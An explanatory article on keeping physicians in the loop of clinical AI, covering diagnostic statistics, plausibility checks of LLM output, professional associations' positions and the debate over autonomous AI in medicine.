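# Keeping a physician in the loop when AI helps with diagnosis and treatment

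## How AI enters a diagnosis and what the physician checks

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and advise on treatment. In most of these uses, a physician reviews the output and accepts or rejects it before it affects the patient's care. This arrangement is called human-in-the-loop AI, or physician-in-the-loop when the human must be a doctor. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which clinicians can confirm, refine or override the algorithm's recommendations at critical decision points. Physicians, regulators and researchers disagree about how well this check protects patients and whether every use of AI needs it.

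### One patient, from history to treatment

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. A nurse measures her blood pressure and oxygen level and records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A physician asks when the pain began, what it feels like, where it spreads and which drugs she takes, and then examines her. The physician uses this information to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the case. Hers includes a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), pneumonia and a strained muscle. Blood tests and a computed tomography (CT) scan narrow the list. The physician then decides what to do for her, which is called management reasoning. This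 is a separate skill from diagnosis, and two physicians who agree that she has a clot may still disagree about which drug to give her or whether she can go home.

AI can come in at nearly every step. The Bundesärztekammer's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025), a position paper from Germany's national medical association, covers the main types. Image readers analyze radiology scans, tissue slides, eye photographs and skin lesions. Other systems interpret ECGs and continuous data from bedside monitors. Some of these are risk scores, which estimate the chance of a future event, such as sepsis in an intensive care patient. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language, can compare possible diagnoses or find the relevant passage in a guideline. For the woman with chest pain, an image reader might mark a possible clot on her CT, a risk score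 might estimate her chance of deteriorating overnight, and an LLM might list possible diagnoses from the physician's summary and then answer a question about treatment.

These systems have not examined the patient, so someone has to notice that she winces, or that one wrist has a weaker pulse than the other, and record it for the AI. David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine told TechTarget that AI still cannot gather and assess cues such as tone of voice and body language (*AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*).

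### A score and a generated answer

Developers usually build an image classifier by supervised learning, in which the software learns to tell scans apart from many examples that experts have already labelled "clot" or "no clot". It then gives each new scan a score, say between 0 and 1. The score is not a diagnosis, and it is a probability only if the developers have calibrated it so that about 80 percent of patients who score 0.8, for example, have a clot. Someone also has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a scan. A lower threshold catches more clots but raises more false alarms. If the woman's scan scores 0.62, the software will flag it at a hospital with a threshold of 0.5 but not at one with a threshold of 0.7.

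An LLM has no such threshold. It has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and builds its answer piece by piece. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that lawyers and regulators call such systems non-deterministic because the same question can produce a different answer when asked again.

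A classifier can miss a clot or flag one that is not there. A hospital can count both errors by comparing the flags with the diagnoses that physicians later confirmed. A classifier that looks only for clots will not flag a torn aorta on the same scan. Its error rates may also change when the scanner or the mix of patients differs from those in training.

LLM errors are harder to count because they can appear anywhere in the text. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) lists hallucinations (plausible but false statements), biases from the training data, and missing context of the kind clinicians weigh without thinking about it. An answer can name the right disease but give the wrong diagnostic criteria, and sound equally confident about both. The Bundesärztekammer concludes that physicians should treat LLM output as a suggestion and question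 it critically.

### What a flag is worth when the disease is rare

Two figures describe how well a classifier separates the sick from the healthy at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Neither one answers the question the physician actually has, which is how likely this flagged patient is to have the disease. That figure is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease:

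positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hospital runs a clot detector over every chest CT it takes, whatever the reason for the scan. The detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, and 20 in 1,000 patients have a clot. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
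|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No flag | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 patients the detector flags, 18 have a clot, or about 16 percent, even though the detector is 90 percent sensitive and 90 percent specific. A negative result is far more reliable, since only 2 of the 884 unflagged patients have a clot.

Now suppose the hospital uses the same detector only where a physician already suspects a clot, and 300 of 1,000 patients have one. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the detector raises 270 correct flags and 70 false ones, and the predictive value rises to 79 percent. But a clear result is less reassuring, because 30 of the 660 patients without a flag have a clot. These figures apply to the woman with chest pain, because her physician ordered the scan on suspicion of a clot. So the physician has to know which patients the hospital scans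 as well as what the software found.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a stricter setting in the first hospital gave 70 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, false alarms would fall from 98 to about 20, and missed clots would rise from 2 to 6.

### How much of the case the physician sees

With a physician in the loop, a radiologist reads the woman's CT whether or not the software has flagged it, and nothing goes into her record without approval. With a physician on the loop, the AI acts and the physician monitors it. The software might issue the report itself on every scan with a very low score, while a radiologist rereads one in twenty of those and all the doubtful ones. Rereading a sample can show that the error rate is climbing, but it doesn't help a patient whose scan fell outside the sample unless someone goes back to that scan. An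 autonomous system's output takes effect without any physician looking at that case.

Medicine already has machines of this last sort. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told TechTarget that he once counted blood cells by eye under a microscope, which took up to an hour and was prone to error, and that a machine now does it more accurately. Counting cells is a much narrower job than diagnosing chest pain. The Bundesärztekammer also describes a more ambitious case, the EU-funded research project MELISSA, which aims to develop a fully automatic platform to calculate insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes.

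According to the Bundesärztekammer, AI can flag suspected brain bleeds on CT so that a radiologist reads those scans sooner, and it can preselect the parts of a long brain-wave recording that contain seizures, which makes reading at least ten times faster. Both uses keep a physician in the loop. The radiologist still reads every CT, so if the software misses a bleed, the radiologist gets to that scan later. But if the neurologist reads only the preselected parts of a recording, a seizure the software missed may never be seen by anyone.

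The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has outlined a finer scale for generative AI, which includes LLMs. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, grades software by how independently it acts and by the harm that follows from relying on a wrong output. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists the levels of independence as non-directive information, action-directing information, supervised action and fully autonomous action. In the emergency department, these might correspond to a list of causes of chest pain, a recommendation to start a particular drug, an order that the software places under a physician's supervision, and an order that it places alone. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that risk generally rises with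 both independence and potential harm. The FDA paper is a request for comment and changes no rules.

### The plausibility check

In a plausibility check, the physician tests whether an AI output fits the patient's history, findings and circumstances. Barish and colleagues, hospital physicians in San Francisco, want the check to begin before the AI produces anything, with the physician first forming their own diagnosis. Suppose the woman's physician does this, then types a summary into an LLM, which returns "pulmonary embolism" with advice to start a blood thinner at once.

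The physician first checks that the input is complete and that the blood results are the patient's own and from that day. A summary might mention chest pain, breathlessness and a normal ECG, for example, but leave out that the pain came on suddenly and tore through to the patient's back. An LLM has only the information someone gives it, so Barish and colleagues recommend a short summary of the most informative features, including those that count against the working diagnosis.

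Then the physician compares the AI's answer with the patient's findings. A clot in the lung would explain her breathlessness and low oxygen but would not readily explain why her blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. The physician also needs to check specific claims in the answer, such as a diagnostic criterion or the accuracy of a test, against a trusted reference.

It also helps to ask what would prove the suggestion wrong and whether anyone has looked for it. Here, a CT scan of the lung arteries that showed no clot would count heavily against it. When an LLM agrees completely with the physician, Barish and colleagues suggest telling it to argue against the favoured diagnosis. This takes little effort and may turn up something, but the objections come from the same model working from the same summary, so they can't replace the scan.

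To find other explanations for the case, Barish and colleagues advise asking the LLM directly for the diagnoses that a physician must not miss. Aortic dissection is one, and it explains both the tearing pain and the uneven blood pressure.

The last question is what happens if the output is wrong, since how much checking is enough depends on the answer. A blood thinner is standard treatment for a clot in the lung, but it can make the bleeding fatal in a patient with a torn aorta. So this physician has good reason to image the aorta before giving the drug, whereas a suggestion to add a blood test would need far less scrutiny. Barish and colleagues would not use LLMs at all for resuscitations and other emergencies where minutes count, for drug doses, or for interactions between drugs.

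How thoroughly a physician can check an AI system's output depends on the system. If it marks a suspected clot on a scan, a radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a clot. A risk score doesn't point to a finding the physician can inspect, so the physician can do little more than confirm the inputs and consider whether the estimate is believable for this patient.

Barish and colleagues illustrate their method with a 70-year-old woman who was receiving the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel for stomach cancer. Her physician was treating her for pneumonia and heart failure, but by the third day she needed more oxygen. An LLM raised the possibility that paclitaxel had damaged her lungs. The physician consulted lung specialists before starting a steroid, and the patient recovered quickly. The first error in this case was the physician's. This teaching case does not show how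 often the method works. The method also depends on physicians following it during busy shifts and resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny.

### How widely physicians use these tools in 2026

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of these, 72 percent used AI in at least one way in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81 percent is for "any awareness or use" of AI and includes 9 percent who were uncertain which tools their practice offers. Most of the use was for paperwork and reading. Only 17 percent of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 percent, while 39 percent used it to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13 percent.

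Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports higher figures from a later survey. Of 1,007 clinicians surveyed in November, 89 percent had used AI for work in the past year, and 53 percent of the primary care doctors had used it to review test results or imaging. The questions differed from the association's, so the gap does not measure growth in AI use.

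Usage logs give a better idea of what clinicians ask AI. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million queries that about 950,000 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence, an LLM-based service that answers medical questions with citations. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52 percent of queries concerned clinical decisions, and only 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that treatment and management made up 33.1 percent of physicians' questions. A physician who uses AI is therefore more likely to be asking about treatment and management than about diagnosis.

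The FDA had authorized more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 76.5 percent of the authorizations through 2025, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026). Authorization does not mean that anyone uses a device, and it is weak evidence that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices whose evaluations had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. MedTech Dive reported after the August discussion paper that no medical device on sale uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the device count leaves out the kind of system to which clinicians sent those 270 million queries.

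## The case for requiring a physician to approve every decision

Physicians in Germany have made one of the strictest versions of this demand. Their representative body, the German Medical Assembly (Deutscher Ärztetag), brings together delegates from the regional medical chambers once a year to set the profession's policy. It passed resolutions on AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026, with increasingly specific demands for physician control.

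In *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Medizin*, Ritter-Rupp (2024) asked her fellow delegates to declare that AI can support and relieve physicians but not replace them, that handing tasks to machines must not gradually erode physicians' skills and experience, and that nobody should follow AI recommendations blindly. The resolution passed by 157 votes to 18, with 18 abstentions, but it did not call for a physician to approve each output.

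In 2025 the delegates of the Deutscher Ärztetag adopted *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht* as resolution II-01 by 201 votes to 5, after amending a text put forward by the board of the Bundesärztekammer. They called for a physician to keep final responsibility for the diagnosis, the decision to treat and the treatment itself, and for AI to support decisions without automating them, though they did not say where support ends and automation begins. They also wanted medical training to preserve the skills that a plausibility check requires. They expected AI to take over parts of some tasks, and they considered the use of established AI methods part of a physician's duty of care once those methods are the medical standard.

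*Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI* (Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that German law require a responsible physician to review and approve every medical decision with immediate consequences for diagnosis or treatment, and prohibit autonomous decisions without that approval. Patients could ask for a physician's assessment at any time, including a second opinion from a physician who uses no AI. Health insurance law would make these requirements a condition for reimbursing AI systems. Delegates to the 2026 assembly adopted the text in May as resolution Ic-147, by 208 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions.

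The resolution is a request to lawmakers and does not bind hospitals. It makes no exception for small or routine decisions. Read literally, it would forbid the fully automatic insulin dosing that the MELISSA project is working on, because no physician could release each dose, unless approving the device's settings in advance counts as release. The delegates did not say whether it does.

### What the American associations ask for

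The American Medical Association (AMA) sounds just as firm in public. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, "Physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Whyte was responding to an essay in the medical journal JAMA, whose authors argued that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

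The AMA's written position is milder. It worked with the Digital Medicine Society on *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework that appeared in August 2026. The framework lists five enduring responsibilities for physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training the next generation. Approving every AI output is not among them. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," the introduction states. Physicians are to help define which work technology can safely support and "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that oversight is not essential everywhere.

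When Owens raised the JAMA essay, Whyte said he didn't think performing a diagnostic test was really the practice of medicine. He meant this as a rebuttal, but it was also a concession, because if reading a test is not the practice of medicine, it is less clear why a physician has to approve each reading.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, has moved from a general principle to a rule with an exception. Writing for the college in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) held that AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of physicians and other clinicians. They granted that AI may outperform clinicians in some instances, but still wanted the physician's training and observations at the center of care because incomplete or faulty data can produce output that misleads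 the physician and endangers the patient. In the same passage, they noted that experts over-rely on automated systems as readily as beginners do, and that training barely changes this. This finding weakens the case for relying on the physician as the safeguard.

The college published a second position paper in September 2026. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) reproduces its four positions, including that AI should promote and not replace physicians' independent clinical judgment. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college would let AI act alone only on rare, low-risk and simple decisions, always with a way to bring in a clinician. Resolution Ic-147 contains no such exception. All three bodies want physicians to stay central to care, but only the German delegates want a physician to approve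 every decision with immediate consequences.

These positions rest on several arguments, which do not all justify the same rule. One way to test them is to imagine a hospital that stops requiring a physician to approve one kind of AI output but keeps a physician in charge of the patient, and then work out what the patient loses.

### Facts that never reach the record

Physicians record only part of what they notice, and an AI system never receives the rest. They write notes quickly, partly for billing, and often leave out a vague worry or an impression of how the patient looked. A contributor to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research company, recalls cases in which "on paper, there was nothing to act on" but something seemed wrong. In each case, the writer acted on instinct and believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome.

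Stories like these show that a physician's hunch can be right, but not how often, since people remember the hunches that were right better than the ones that led to a needless scan.

Some experimental evidence also indicates that LLMs do worse when a case is still open. Medical Economics describes a study in which researchers took LLMs step by step through 29 standardized written cases. With complete information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time. But they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 percent of the time. Physicians need the differential early, when the record contains the least information. Newer models may well narrow that gap, but no improvement will let a model account for a clinical sign that nobody entered in the record.

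The argument favors a check by someone who has met the patient. In the earlier example of the woman with chest pain, the emergency physician who felt her uneven pulse is in a position to doubt an AI's advice to start a blood thinner. The radiologist who approves the software's report on her CT scan may never see her and may know little more about her than the software does. If the hospital dropped the radiologist's approval, she might lose a second look at the images, which could matter a great deal, but the emergency physician would still know about her pulse. So the argument supports a decision by the treating clinician before treatment begins, but not a physician's approval at every step. It barely applies to a blood count, because the sample contains everything the machine needs.

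Hospitals could also try to record more of these facts. That would help, but physicians often can't tell which detail matters until they see an answer that doesn't fit it. This is a reason to have a physician check the case after the AI gives its output as well as before.

### Two men with the same cancer

Even a complete record would not settle what to do for many patients, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing tests, treatments and follow-up has no single correct answer, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. Clinical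 trials and guidelines are skewed toward the kinds of people researchers studied, and real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals.

In an essay that NDTV republished, Parsons gives the example of Marcus and Tomás, two 68-year-olds who have just learned that they have a slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes in sexual function, or have regular tests and biopsies and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a study that followed men for 15 years and found that fewer than 3 in 100 died of prostate cancer with either approach, though the cancer spread about twice as often under monitoring.

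Marcus is otherwise healthy, so the tumor has time to become dangerous. He cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, and he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumor does, and he saw radiation leave a friend diminished. He is relieved when his doctor recommends monitoring.

The two choices differ for both medical and personal reasons. Tomás's heart failure is surely in his chart, so an AI system with access to the chart could conclude that early treatment offers him less than it offers Marcus. Marcus's dread of waiting and Tomás's memory of his friend change how bad each outcome would be for each man. Opposite decisions can therefore both be right, even when the probabilities are the same.

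This is the best argument for keeping physicians in treatment decisions, but it supports a conversation with the patient more than a physician's approval. Suppose an AI recommends monitoring for both men, and a physician who has spoken to neither of them approves both recommendations. Monitoring is medically defensible for each man, and the physician has complied with Ic-147. But Marcus can't live with that plan, and requiring his own approval would have helped him.

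The argument also gives little support for having physicians review AI diagnoses. In Parsons's example, biopsies settle the diagnosis before the difficult part begins, and he acknowledges that for a clear-cut problem, an AI diagnosis may be enough to get someone the right care.

Parsons also writes that AI does not know what a patient has been through or which risks the patient would accept. A physician meeting Tomás for the first time wouldn't know either and would have to ask, which an LLM can also do. We would need evidence beyond this example to know whether patients would tell an LLM as much, and whether it would use their answers as well as a good physician does. Tomás's doctor gives good advice largely because she has treated him for years, and many patients have no such doctor. The AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, which accompanies the framework, concedes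 that too many patients face delayed or limited access to appropriate care.

### Someone who answers for the decision

Parsons and Rodman put most weight on accountability. They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows." In their view, a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

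This argument depends on how physicians respond to fear of blame, which can also work against the patient. A physician who fears blame may order a scan that protects the physician more than it helps the patient.

Parsons and Rodman write that the clinician truly owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. Approval alone does not meet this condition. A physician who approves 40 AI reports in an hour has 90 seconds for each and will have reasoned about few of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that a general statement that a human is "in the loop" does not settle who is responsible, and that patients should be able to identify the responsible clinician and institution.

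Medicine already holds people responsible for results they haven't individually reviewed. The head of a hospital laboratory chooses the blood count machine, checks its calibration and can switch it off, and is accountable for thousands of automated counts that no physician has looked at one by one. A physician on the loop could be responsible for a narrow AI system in a similar way. But when the decision is whether to give a particular woman a blood thinner, accountability in Parsons and Rodman's sense requires a person who has thought about her case. The accountability argument therefore supports review when someone has to weigh risks for an individual, and a named, responsible supervisor for other decisions.

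Physicians are unsure how much responsibility they should bear. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a 2025 interview study in the UK, found that most of the participating clinicians, administrators and AI developers wanted clinicians to bear the ultimate responsibility for patient outcomes. Many disagreed about how far responsibility extends to developers and institutions. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for wrong AI advice falls on the developers. The ethics commission of the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) takes a similar position in *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), which says that physicians keep responsibility for diagnosis and treatment but that individual physicians must not carry the whole burden of introducing and using these systems. The sponsors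 of Ic-147 go further and ask that physicians not be liable for an AI system's malfunctions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the physician bears the risk.

### What patients say they want

The last argument is that patients will not trust care that no physician takes responsibility for. Supporters often cite surveys, but these support a slightly different claim.

The college's 2026 paper cites a figure of nearly 60 percent of Americans, which two sources describe differently. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) describes it as the share who would be uncomfortable if their physician relied on AI in their care, while epocrates describes it as the share who worry that AI would worsen their relationship with clinicians. On either reading, the respondents object to AI in care that a clinician still provides, so physician approval alone would not remove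 their discomfort.

Daneshvar and colleagues cite a December 2019 survey in which 95.7 percent of 926 respondents thought it important to be told when an AI program had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 86.5 percent thought so for a small role. Most were also concerned about misdiagnosis and about having less time with clinicians. These answers predate ChatGPT, and they support telling patients about AI, which a hospital can do with or without a physician's review. The distrust is also not uniform, since patients in the survey that Thompson reported were more comfortable than doctors with AI-driven decisions.

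The argument from trust better supports another part of Ic-147, the patient's right to a physician's assessment on request. Patients who distrust AI could use that right without it being imposed on everyone else. The right to a second opinion free of AI may be hard to honor, though. Daneshvar and colleagues note that developers build AI into electronic records and search engines, often without physicians knowing. A physician can't promise an AI-free opinion without knowing which of the hospital's tools contain AI.

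### The profession's own interest

Physicians wrote or led most of these documents, and they have a stake in whether their approval is required. In May 2026 the AMA and DiMe held a working session on the physician's role. The first objective on its agenda was to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" (DiMe, 2026), so the organizers had already assumed that such responsibilities exist. Another objective was to prepare a "scope of practice framework". In the United States, scope of practice means the services that the law lets a profession provide, and physicians have long fought over it with nurse practitioners and other clinicians. The shared roadmap calls on policymakers to make rules that support "physician-led care". In Germany, Ic-147 ties reimbursement to physician oversight, which would make physicians' work a condition of payment for clinical AI.

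None of this makes the arguments wrong. Companies that sell autonomous systems have an opposing interest, and some of the associations' demands don't seem self-serving. The ACP, for example, wants the time AI saves to go to longer visits rather than more patients. According to the university's account of their commentary, Parsons has no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

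The self-interest matters most at the step from "a person must decide" to "a physician must decide", because the arguments above support the first claim much more strongly than the second. A nurse may notice the weak pulse first. A nurse practitioner who had looked after Tomás for years could have talked with him about his friend's radiation. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a 2026 study, critical care nurses described the authority to decide and accountability for the decision as inseparable, and counted themselves among those accountable. One said that nurses question even doctors' orders, so they could not simply follow an AI. Physicians can reply that weighing a blood thinner against a possible aortic tear takes their training, and they have a strong case for that decision. The AMA's framework allows other clinicians, patients and technology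 to take on some of the work, but gives physicians a central role in defining which parts.

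## The case for letting AI handle some medical tasks alone

The JAMA essay that Whyte was answering rejects the assumption that a physician's approval makes AI safer. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five "cognitive" tasks: taking a history, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. Their argument does not cover surgery, childbirth or other hands-on work.

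### From better answers to no physician

The authors reviewed articles published since January 2024 and concluded that LLMs already match or beat physicians at all five tasks. Some of their most striking figures come from simulated consultations, in which Google's AMIE, an LLM built for medical conversation, and a group of primary care physicians interviewed patient actors in 159 cases. Physician graders approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97 percent of cases, against 50 percent for the physicians, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases, against 37 percent for the physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). But AMIE and the physicians both typed in a chat window, which suits an LLM better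 than a physician.

In another study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex real cases, working from written accounts. Twenty internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. Microsoft tested software that ordered tests within a budget on 56 difficult cases. The software reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at a cost of $2,396 a case compared with $2,963 for the physicians, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison favors the software.

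The authors expect the gap to widen. Most of the studies predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and many researchers tested LLMs without adapting them to the task. Physicians, meanwhile, may lose skill as they come to rely on AI. The authors also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is defensible, since a better model will probably beat physicians if an old one did, while an old model's loss is weak evidence of how its successor will do. But the same reasoning makes the forecast very hard to test, because newer models keep arriving and any unfavorable result can be dismissed as out of date.

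This alone would only be a reason to give every physician an AI system. To justify removing the physician, the authors also need to show that where AI alone is better than physicians alone, a physician who can change its answers tends to make them worse. Emanuel explained to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a physician reviewing 1,000 cases has one error to find and 999 correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones. The authors cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, in which adding a human improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. They attribute part of the harm to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. The BMJ article *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing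 AI capabilities?* (2026) agrees that AI can outperform humans who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but cautions that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

The paper compares medicine with chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 they no longer could. In chess, however, the human and the computer both see the whole board, whereas a physician who has examined the patient may know something that the AI does not. The case for letting AI work alone is therefore most convincing where the reviewing physician has only the information that the AI has, as when approving a recommendation from the chart alone. The paper makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

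They forecast, as quoted by Owens, that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for real cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". But Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has settled when such a system may treat people, who is responsible for its mistakes or how anyone will pay for it. Axios covered a separate industry report with a more cautious forecast. It projects that humans will stay in the loop on decisions for another five years while handing off tasks such as prescription refills, and that regulators will approve autonomous clinical decisions in "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios" within a decade.

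### What the authors stand to gain

Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Kent Anderson, who writes about scientific publishing, called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. But Prasad, a physician who also replied to the essay, thought its central claim "absolutely possible" and was surprised that anyone would disagree.

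Curai itself keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla disclosed the investment and called for experiments that put AI in control. A company like Curai would presumably save money if it no longer had to pay physicians to supervise. Emanuel, by contrast, dismissed for years Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85 percent of physicians' work by 2035. He changed his mind only after reading a book by Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco.

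The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to check the essay's selection and interpretation of studies. Google and Microsoft also tested their own systems, so the essay would rest partly on developers' evidence even if none of its four authors had such interests.

### Simulated patients and real outcomes

Whyte objected that many of the studies were simulations, that they were not blinded, and that not all of them supported the thesis, according to TecnoAndroid. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote on X that the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel concedes much of this. He told Southwick that only a few studies had taken place in real clinical situations, and that a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment was holding back better ones. He also replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it doesn't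 justify a hospital removing a physician today.

The evidence cited for this position includes one study of real patients. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. An AI interviewed each patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and decided what to do. Graders rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1 percent of cases and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1 percent.

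This is much closer to practice than an interview with an actor, but the setting was narrow. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a virtual urgent care study with the same design, in which most patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints and the graders were not blinded. Physicians may not have read the recommendations available to them, so the result doesn't establish that they considered good advice and rejected it. The AI made no recommendation in 21 percent of cases because its confidence was too low. That may even be a strength, because a system that can identify its doubtful cases can pass them to a physician, but a physician must still be available to take them.

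A further objection is that even a perfectly blinded study of real patients could show that AI improves the process of care without showing that patients benefit. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, who co-wrote the method for checking LLMs that Barish and colleagues published, draws on decades of work to improve the quality of hospital care. He points out that hospitals have often improved a process, such as how closely staff follow a guideline, without making patients healthier. Most of the studies in the essay measure such processes. In a recent randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

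The Kenyan trial tested AI as an adviser to clinicians, so it does not refute a claim about AI alone. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians reduced the AI's benefit. But the trial shows that a plan that looks better on paper may not improve patients' health. The Cedars-Sinai study cannot rule out the same problem for autonomous AI, because it graded recommendations and did not measure whether patients recovered.

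### What patients manage to tell an AI

Wachter accepts more of the argument than most critics do. He wrote that AI, given a curated set of facts, will often outperform humans in diagnosis and management, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. His first reply, *On Straw Men and Doormen*, questioned who would curate those facts, since patients usually don't know which parts of their story matter and a physician has to draw them out.

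His evidence was a study that Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what care to seek, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home.

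| | LLM alone | People using an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the comparison group on either measure. On their own, the models chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time.

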